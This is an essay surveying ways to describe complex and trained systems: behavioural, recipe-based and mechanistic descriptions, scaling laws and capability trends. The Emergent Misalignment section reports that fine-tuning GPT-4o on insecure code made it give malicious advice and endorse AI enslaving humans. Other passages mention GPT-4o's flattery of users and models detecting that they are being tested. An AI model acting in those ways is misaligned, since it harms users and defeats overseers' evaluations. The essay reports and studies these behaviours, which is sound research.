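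Suppose the box has one button and one lamp. The first press turns the lamp on, the second turns it off and the third turns it on again. After recording enough presses, the engineer can use the rule "each press reverses the lamp" to predict what the lamp will do. The box might contain a spring latch, two transistors or a person with a switch. Ashby agreed that the engineer can't use the record to tell apart mechanisms that give the same outputs, which was von Neumann's complaint in his letter to Wiener. But Ashby thought that people already deal with most objects by their behaviour. A child learns to open a door by turning the handle, without seeing how the handle moves the latch.

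Ashby also had an answer to the problem of memory. He imagined visiting a friend whose dog cringes in a corner whenever a car passes. Nothing the visitor can see in the room explains this, but the friend knows that a car hit the dog six months earlier. One could explain the cringing by describing the dog's present brain state, or by describing the accident and leaving out the brain. Ashby concluded that an observer who can't see part of a system's state can often make up for it by including past events. This is easy for a language model with fixed weights, because the only relevant past is the text it has received so far, but for a person it could require recording a lifetime.

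Ashby thought that anyone studying a very large system had to give up on knowing all of it, and should look for a partial description that is complete in itself. If *f* is the rule that turns the system's state *s* into its next state, and *g*(*s*) is the part of the state that we choose to record, then *g*(*f*(*s*)) should depend only on *g*(*s*). In other words, the current values of the recorded variables should be enough to determine their next values.

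The adder shows that whether someone can find a rule depends on which variables they record. The last binary digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so recording those digits is enough to find a perfect rule. Someone who records only the twenty-first digits will find that 0 and 0 sometimes give 0 and sometimes 1, because there may be a carry from digits they didn't record. A gas in a cylinder has a few variables that depend almost entirely on one another. Nobody has found a similarly short list of variables that determines what a language model will write next.

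### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The *physical stance* means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, for example by following the voltages in its circuits. This is hopeless for predicting a move, but it can predict that an unplugged machine won't respond. The *design stance* means assuming that the parts do what their designers intended. Given enough time, someone who knows the program could work through its instructions to find the computer's move.

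Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the computer as if it knew the position, wanted to win and chose its moves rationally. We then look for the best move and predict that the computer will play it. If a pawn attacks the computer's queen, we can expect the computer to save the queen unless it has a better move. Predicting this way takes a few seconds and works for any competent program on any hardware. Dennett wrote that the best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in practice from the other two stances.

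Using the intentional stance is like predicting a sum from the specification "adds two numbers". In both cases, we work out what the system is supposed to do and assume that it does it, so the prediction can fail when the system has a fault. If a programming error makes the chess computer lose its queen in one rare type of position, we cannot predict the blunder from the intentional stance, and we need to examine the program to explain it.

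The intentional stance has a second limit when the machine plays much better than the person predicting its moves. A weak player can't tell which move is best in a difficult position, so they can't predict the move of a program that finds it. They can still predict with great confidence that the program will win. The stance then gives a partial description, which predicts the result but few of the moves leading to it.

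### Real patterns

Dennett later considered whether a description that is sometimes wrong can describe anything real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that data contain a pattern if they can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. He printed six versions of a 900-dot picture of alternating black and white blocks, with random noise ranging from 1% to 50%.

Listing every dot takes 900 bits. With the striped pattern, we can instead describe the stripes in a few words and list the exceptions. If a share *p* of the dots are wrong, the list of exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*):

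| Share of wrong dots | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise the pattern is gone. At 25%, using the pattern saves little if every dot matters, but a person who leaves out the exceptions can still describe the picture in one short phrase and be right about three dots in four. Dennett thought that either including the exceptions or leaving them out could be reasonable, depending on how serious errors are and how much work it takes to avoid them. Two people might see different patterns in the same data, each with its own rate of error, and both could make successful predictions.

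He took a more dynamic example from John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Five cells in a certain arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find out where it will be after 4,000 steps, one can apply the rules to every cell 4,000 times or count 1,000 cells along the diagonal. The second method gives the wrong answer if the glider hits something on the way.

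The saving in calculation becomes enormous if the pattern is large enough. Gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life can be combined into a universal computer, and Dennett imagined one that plays chess. An observer who recognised that it was playing chess could roughly predict its moves by thinking about chess, without calculating the states of an astronomical number of cells.

This argument is consistent with von Neumann's. He compared the length of a description of a machine's structure with the length of a full account of what it does, while Dennett's chess observer accepts occasional mistakes in order to predict with little computation. A large system could have no short complete description and still have many useful patterns of this kind.

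### Group behaviour from pairwise mechanisms

Researchers who study complex systems often have only a record of what the parts did, such as the activity of brain regions or the positions of birds in a flock. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, warned against assuming that such a record shows the mechanism. Parts that interact only in pairs can produce statistical patterns that seem to belong to a whole group.

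Their example has three magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. Every pair tends to point in opposite directions, but with only two directions available, at least one pair must match. Near absolute zero, the system takes six of the eight possible arrangements with equal probability and avoids all-up and all-down.

Each spin alone is equally likely to be up or down, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so three independent spins would have 3 bits. But these three have only six equally likely arrangements, so their joint uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. The difference, 0.415 bits, measures the total dependence among the spins. Each pair matches a third of the time, which corresponds to a dependence of only about 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits for the three pairs together. The remaining 0.17 bits appear only when all three spins are considered at once. If one spin is up, each of the others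 has a two-thirds chance of being down, but if two are up, the third is certainly down.

In this small example the behaviour doesn't resemble the mechanism, but that conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, counts a system's behaviour as pairwise if the logarithm of the probability of each arrangement is a sum of terms that involve at most two parts. By that definition the three spins show only pairwise behaviour at any temperature above absolute zero. Near absolute zero, one can work out the group pattern from the pairs. Every arrangement has either one matching pair or three, and if each pair matches a third of the time, the average number of matching pairs is one. There must therefore always be exactly one, which rules out all-up and all-down.

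Similar patterns can arise without any conflict between the parts. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) describes a condition in which two of three normally distributed variables correlate with the third but not with each other. The total of two dice has the same structure. Each die gives a little information about the total, but together they determine it.

In *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024) asked the reverse question, whether a real group mechanism leaves a recognisable trace in behaviour. They simulated 200 spins and, separately, 200 people spreading an idea. Most interactions were between pairs, but some groups of three had an extra rule. In the model of spreading ideas, for example, a person became more likely to adopt the idea if both other members of the group already had it. They then compared these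 groups with sets of three connected only by pairwise links.

Pairwise measures of how well one unit's past predicts another's next state barely distinguished the two. A measure of all three units together did distinguish them, as long as the group rule was strong enough. In the spin model, this difference disappeared once the pairwise forces were strong enough to align the whole system. The right measurement of behaviour can therefore reveal something about the mechanism, although the researchers in this experiment already knew which mechanisms were possible because they had programmed them. Pérez-Reche concludes that observation can't identify a mechanism without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed records over time, or interventions.

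In *With Behaviors Like These in Complex Systems, Who Needs Mechanisms?*, a commentary on the study, Marinazzo (2025) argued that reconstructing every interaction is often impossible, and that accurate predictions often don't require it. However, he considered mechanisms indispensable for predicting what happens when someone intervenes or conditions change, such as how starlings flock in fog.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

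The same disagreement now exists about large AI models. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to explain a trained network by finding understandable parts and steps inside it. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

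Supporters of this view mainly argue that AI models are complex systems, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't say why they made a decision, such as choosing one parking space over the one next to it.

Conventional weather forecasts ignore molecules, but they still describe the mechanism at a coarser level, by dividing the atmosphere into boxes and applying the laws of motion and heat to each one. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, would be a better example for Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. It learned from decades of past weather without being given those laws, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures. Even so, the data it starts from come partly from physics-based models.

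Their second argument is about length. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. They doubt that the weights can be reduced to such an explanation, and suggest that if they could, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. The adder is a counterexample to that last step, because one line describes what it does, but a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 317 of them to do it. Their claim that a short explanation loses the edge cases, where the risks often lie, is more convincing, but it applies equally to short summaries of behaviour and of mechanism.

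The third argument is the field's record, which Hendrycks and Hiscott describe as a series of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, found components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a small number of active features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

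Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. This still requires looking inside the model, so their essay is an argument for describing the mechanism at a coarser level. It supports a purely behavioural description only indirectly.

Others draw the opposite lesson from biology. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, had already argued that explaining a network piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that researchers need mechanistic interpretability for that. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered sceptics in general by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be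 easier to understand than organisms, which biologists haven't given up on. The opening post of *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, asked why sparse autoencoders and representation engineering couldn't both be useful. It mentioned "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one feature and made its model talk constantly about the bridge.

Potts nevertheless thought that the gains in safety up to 2025 had come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and careful software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its circuits helped to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability,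 because he expected the tests to fail eventually as the stakes rose.

More recent work has not settled the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to mid-2026 and describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. It also holds that behavioural tests alone are insufficient, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of the mechanistic approach's record is therefore stronger than their claim that the approach is mistaken in principle, which rests mainly on analogies that either side can use.

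### Capability trends

Behavioural description has been more successful at tracking the overall progress of AI. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the estimated chance of success is

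1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 91% of tasks that take a person 2.7 hours. Nothing in the calculation refers to the model's weights.

METR's first major report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in March 2025, so the trend implied roughly seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend correctly predicted that the horizon would grow, but the highest reported figure was nearly four times what it implied.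 This comparison is rough because the newer figures use harder tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between them best predicts the model's score on the benchmark. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above the trend and 5 points higher than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, a 5-point rise would have taken about four months. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

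Governments and companies can use these measures to anticipate how capable models will be next year, which nobody can yet do by examining weights. Like the insurer's death rate, the measures don't predict individual events, such as which programming error a model with an index of 174 will overlook tomorrow. A trend in capabilities is also less reliable than a gas law, because physicists know why the averages in a gas hold and when they fail. METR's doubling time changed by about half in less than two years, and nobody could have told from the earlier curve when that would happen.

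## The view that learned systems are best described by how they were trained

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone can summarise a brain the way physicists summarise a gas, and proposed describing a learned system by how it was trained. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but after training, its knowledge of those objects is spread over millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that lecturers can teach students how the code works, but nobody they knew could say how the trained network recognises a cat, even though every weight can be inspected.

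The code is also easier to reuse than the weights, because a person who has it can change the objective or the data and train a different network. The weights alone provide a network for one task and little idea how to adapt it.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The illustrative wiring list for von Neumann's visual brain takes up 8 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. So the genome can't list the connections one by one, which fits von Neumann's guess that genes contain only general cues. Lillicrap and Kording limited their proposal to "at least for the moment" because someone might still find a compact language for describing trained networks.

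### Tic-tac-toe and Go

They expected that some tasks could be described briefly and others could not. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Even with only 100 sensible choices at each of 800 moves, there would be 10^1600 games, and writers of Go manuals have largely failed to reduce strong play to a few principles. A Go player who knows a few rules would generally still improve a lot by learning more.

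The number of games can't be the whole explanation, since one line describes the adder, which has far more possible inputs than tic-tac-toe has games. Perfect play in Go also has a short, complete description, which is to examine every possible continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish this, so the claim about Go only makes sense for rules that a player can apply in a reasonable time.

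Recognising objects is also difficult to describe because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Nobody could work out from first principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often carry them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used a similar example, that tyres are usually black. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), he argued that if programmers wrote all such facts into an AI's source code, the code would become too long and complicated to understand. The alternative is to write an algorithm that learns the facts.

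Lillicrap and Kording divide the description of a learned system into two parts. The first is the architecture, objective and learning rule, which are compact principles that people can communicate. The second is the training data, which are not compact. Reading every image and label aloud to a colleague would not convey much.

### Design and search

Engineers usually understand what they build, and Alex Flint's *Search versus design* offers an explanation of why training is different. In *design*, people build an artefact out of parts and make sure, as they go, that each part has a simple and accurate story. For example, a programmer can think of a database as rows and tables without knowing where its bits are in the computer's memory. In *search*, people choose an objective and let a program try candidates until one scores well. Training is a kind of search, and it works whether or not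 the result has a simple story.

Flint imagined someone who has never heard of sorting algorithms and trains a network to put whole numbers in order. The network passes every test, but the tests only go up to some longest list and largest number, and nothing guarantees correct answers beyond those. If a single mistake could kill people, Flint would not use the network without first taking it apart and understanding each piece. Dijkstra had reached the same conclusion about the multiplier, but the multiplier's designers knew what each part was for.

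A network that labels pictures as cats or dogs has a simple story for its users, who put in a picture and get out a label. A car has such a story for the whole vehicle, another for the engine and others for the engine's parts, but Flint argued that the network has none below the top level. He accepted that trees and human bodies contain distinct subsystems even though natural selection, which is also a search process, produced them. So search can produce understandable parts, but it doesn't supply an explanation of them.

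This is a good argument for the recipe view, because the recipe is the part of a learned system that people wrote. It applies less well to the recipe's details. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error. Researchers can say exactly what each line of the training code does, but often can't explain why the code as a whole works so well.

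### Short processes with complicated results

*Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay its writer labels intuitive speculation, argues that any short algorithm for intelligence would learn until it "looks like noise". One reason comes from a proof by the computer scientist Shane Legg. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can write a second program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite bit. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, although the second program is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex too.

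The proof shows that no short program can learn everything. It relies on a sequence built to defeat one particular predictor, and ordinary text isn't built that way, so the proof doesn't rule out a short program that predicts text well.

Another reason the essay gives is that a file compressed as far as possible looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. But a file can look random and still be compressible. Before training, a program fills a network with random-looking weights calculated from a *seed*, a single number that might have only a few digits. Anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce the weights exactly. So we can't tell just by looking at weights that resemble noise whether they have a short description.

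Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, drew a general principle from the contrast between a simple process and its complicated result. Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest adequate explanation, and in physics it favours theories with few parameters. Krakauer thinks it fails for genomes and deep networks, which hold a great deal of information, but that a "Meta-Ockham" razor applies to the processes that build them. Natural selection and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, are both simple processes.

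Krakauer remarks that the logic of natural selection is essentially the same for a bacterium and a mammal. This supports his principle, but it also shows why the process alone doesn't describe either organism. To determine which one evolves, we would have to add the long history of environments and accidents. Krakauer also wants researchers to search the large models for simpler regularities, and cites a project that trained a network on dark-matter dynamics and then extracted an algebraic formula from it.

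### Predicting a model's loss from its size and data

If a recipe describes a learned system, we should be able to use it to predict something about the system before training it. *Scaling laws* are the most successful predictions of this kind. They predict a language model's *loss* on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

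The best-known formula comes from a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann, who trained over 400 models in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fitted poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

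Hoffmann's team used its results to choose the size of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and which they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its loss should be

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

At this loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 14%. Doubling both the number of weights and the amount of data would take four times as much computation and reduce the loss to about 1.94.

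Forecasts with formulas like this can be very accurate. Before training a model with 25 billion weights, the open research project Marin published a forecast of the model's final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% and took 300 times less computation than the training run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for a smaller model in the same 2026 series. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that physicists predicted the losses of five particle-physics models to within 0.7%, using only smaller training runs.

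These percentages make the forecasts look a little better than they are, because most of the loss cannot be removed by increasing size or data. Guessing 1.82 for Chinchilla, without considering its size or data, would be wrong by only 8%. An error of 0.2% in its total loss would be about 2.5% of the part that depends on size and data, so the forecast would still be good.

### Disagreements about scaling laws

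OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, the first influential one, recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for every weight. Developers who followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the 20-to-1 ratio holds under three ways of counting Chinchilla's weights.

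The formula is less reliable at the extremes. Because it adds separate terms for weights and data, it implies that extra data reduces the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this effect and found that large models gain more. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own largest test runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's runs. The two formulas give similar losses in the middle of the tested range, but for the largest training runs, the ratios of data to weights that they imply are best differ by a factor of 100.

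Small experiments can also hide the regularity completely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million or more weights, varying hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each weight adjustment. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no reliable scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million weights, 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. So predicting a small model's loss requires much more detail about its training than predicting a large model's, for which a rough recipe is enough.

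Nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Boyle's law, which was also discovered long before it was explained. They say no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic cases, so researchers still have to train a set of smaller models before forecasting the loss of a larger one.

### From loss to abilities

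Most users care about what a model can do, which the loss indicates only indirectly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, their scores rise steadily on some tasks but level off or fall on others. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a simple power law in computation describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed. This doesn't contradict the other results, because popular benchmarks may well be among the tasks that scale smoothly.

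Some of the irregularity comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and a wrong one 50%. If a larger model gives them 30% and 40%, it has improved a lot but still gets no marks. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities first, then converts them into test scores. For its smaller models, the scores stay close to chance while the probabilities improve smoothly.

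Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast other networks' scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a conventional formula. But it needs a model's scores from earlier in training, so it predicts later behaviour partly from earlier behaviour. The forecasting network is also a learned system, and nobody has a short account of how it makes its forecasts.

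### Training runs that differ only in chance

A training recipe usually leaves some things to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen tested how much this matters. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy was almost identical across runs, ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%.

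The researchers then tried sentences that used the same words in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that mainly checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66%. A likely explanation is that the training data contained few such cases, so a run could do well on it either by checking for shared words or by taking some account of who did what. The recipe didn't determine which of these a run learned.

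Other properties vary much less. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different starting weights often develop similar internal representations, though how similar depends on the measure. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that language models with the same loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ.

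A training recipe without its random seed describes a group of possible models. Researchers can use the recipe to predict the models' average loss very well, but to learn what the models have in common and where they differ, they have to train several and compare them. Adding the seed narrows the group to a single model if the hardware also does its calculations in the same order, since a different order can change the rounding. But reading the seed wouldn't help anyone guess how that model judges sentences about doctors and lawyers.

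### Emergent misalignment

A small change in training can also have a much broader effect than its content suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The 6,000 examples showed an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

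In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't produce the broad change, although the assistant's code was just as insecure. A summary such as "fine-tuned on insecure code" would therefore have left out the most important detail, and few people would have known in advance that it mattered.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why emergent misalignment produces much worse answers to some questions than to others. They recorded the original model's internal activity as it read each question, before any fine-tuning, and could partly predict from this how badly the fine-tuned model would answer. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment, but found no strong example.

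The second result gives the recipe view some support, because it suggests that the outcome doesn't depend much on how the fine-tuning is done. The first result gives it less support, because Zhang and colleagues couldn't predict the effect of the new examples from the recipe for the earlier training alone. They had to look inside the model which that training had produced.

### Recipes with terabytes of data

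One objection to the recipe view is that a recipe includes its training data, which can be much larger than the model. Marin trained its 25-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, this is about 2.4 terabytes of text, whereas the weights take up 50 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the data included, the recipe is nearly 50 times as long as the list of weights it was supposed to shorten.

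Lillicrap and Kording answer that a recipe only has to refer to the data. Marin does this by naming three public collections of text and code and publishing programs that reconstruct the exact training mixture from them. Anyone who can download the collections can use this short description, just as anyone who knows addition can use the short description "adds two numbers". Most developers of leading models keep much of their data private, so outsiders often have no data to refer to.

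But a link can shorten any description. Marin's weights are also public, and a link to them is as short as a link to the training data. The recipe is therefore no shorter than the weights if links count as descriptions, and it is longer if they don't, because it then has to include the data itself. So for a language model, only the training principles are a compact description, and they don't determine what the model has learned.

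Go is a better case for the recipe view. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. The program was given the rules and generated all its training data by playing against itself. A few pages of code, the rules of Go and a seed determine the millions of weights in a network that plays better than any human. Lillicrap and Kording used Go as their example of a task with no compact description, but in this sense the recipe is a compact description of the network that plays it.

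Such a description is complete but very slow to use. Marin's largest model took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, whereas producing one token from the finished weights takes about 5 × 10^10. Someone who had only the recipe would have to train the model, and so produce the weights, before getting the first token, which would take about two trillion times as much work. The recipe is more useful for questions about models that don't exist yet, such as how much the loss would fall if the developer doubled the data. The developer can calculate that from the scaling formula in one line of arithmetic, but not from the weights.

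## The view that a complicated mechanism can be described in simpler parts

A trained network has too many weights for anyone to read, and its training recipe doesn't explain how it gets from an input to an output. But a mechanism can be described without listing every part. For example, "a full adder, 64 times, each carry feeding the next" describes a 64-bit adder. Some researchers therefore think there is an option between raw structure and outward behaviour, and they expect many complicated systems, perhaps including language models, to have a shorter description of their mechanism. Such a description is possible only if the system has parts that make sense separately.

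### Herbert Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave a classic argument for expecting such parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished piece of work, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on.

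Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a watchmaker adds a part. To complete a unit of *n* parts, a watchmaker has to add, on average,

(0.99^−*n* − 1) / 0.01

parts, including those lost to interruptions. For Tempus *n* is 1,000, and the result is about 2.3 million. For Hora *n* is 10, and the result is 10.6. Hora needs 111 units for a watch, or about 1,170 additions, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's own rougher estimate was 4,000.

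Simon argued that complex organisms could only have evolved in a similar way, through stable intermediate forms. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*, because the parts of each subsystem interact strongly with each other and only weakly with everything else. One can study a subsystem mostly on its own, then treat it as a single part of something larger. This makes the description much shorter, because there are fewer interactions to include. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact, but only 4,995 if parts and units interact only within Hora's groups of ten.

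The story explains why stable units speed up assembly, but it doesn't show that the units will interact weakly once assembled. It is also a poor model of how networks learn. Training adjusts all the weights at once, and an interruption loses almost no progress because developers can save the weights to a file. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, it must be for some other reason.

### Marr's cash register

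In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to explain any machine that processes information. He thought studying neurons alone would explain vision no better than studying feathers alone would explain flight.

Marr's main example was a cash register. The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and paying for them in two piles shouldn't change the total. The *algorithmic level* covers how the machine represents numbers and which steps it follows. It can add Arabic numerals from the right and carry, but Roman numerals would need another procedure. The *implementation level* covers the cogs or transistors that perform the steps.

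Marr's computational level specifies what a system computes and why, and his implementation level describes the full mechanism. The algorithmic level is a shorter description between the two. Marr considered the levels only loosely related, because different algorithms can produce the same sums and different materials can run the same algorithm. Researchers therefore have to study the machine to find its algorithm.

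### Wentworth's gearbox

Looking inside a system takes effort. In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth considered what people gain from doing so if they only care about the system's outputs. He imagined a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the winning statistical model is extremely accurate. However, it can't distinguish a box with three gears from a box with five that turns the wheel in the same way.

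Wentworth accepted that a statistical model is enough when there is plenty of data and neither the inputs nor the system will change. But if people turned the crank by hand in every measurement, the data don't cover the speeds a motor could reach. The box might also have a switch that disconnects the gears but that nobody has ever used. Someone who has seen the gears can predict what will happen in both cases.

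One example comes from economics. In nearly a century of data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by printing money. In the 1970s central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it, and inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted that the pattern would break down, using simple models of how individuals form expectations and make decisions. Those models left out almost everything about real people, so a very coarse description of the parts can still be useful.

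Wentworth also pointed out that dividing a system into parts takes work, since anyone who treats a gearbox as two smaller gearboxes must check that there is no hidden connection between them. They can then predict how one half will behave after a hammer hits the other, even if nobody has tried this before.

It is sometimes possible to work out a mechanism without looking inside it. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later compared the results with what he knew about how people make dice, and concluded that one die was slightly short along the axis from 3 to 4 and that the hollowed-out pips had shifted the centre of mass. He could infer this from the rolls only because he already knew roughly what was inside a die, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the inside of a language model.

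### Explanations inside trained networks

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. In Marr's terms, researchers know everything about a network's implementation but usually don't know its algorithm.

The argument starts from the fact that networks can handle examples they haven't seen. The world has regularities, so the training data have them too, and a network that does well on new examples must have learned some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the internal steps that use these regularities as an explanation of the network's output. They call an account of the network faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own. A table of sums would match every output of the adder but fail this test, because it has no carrying step.

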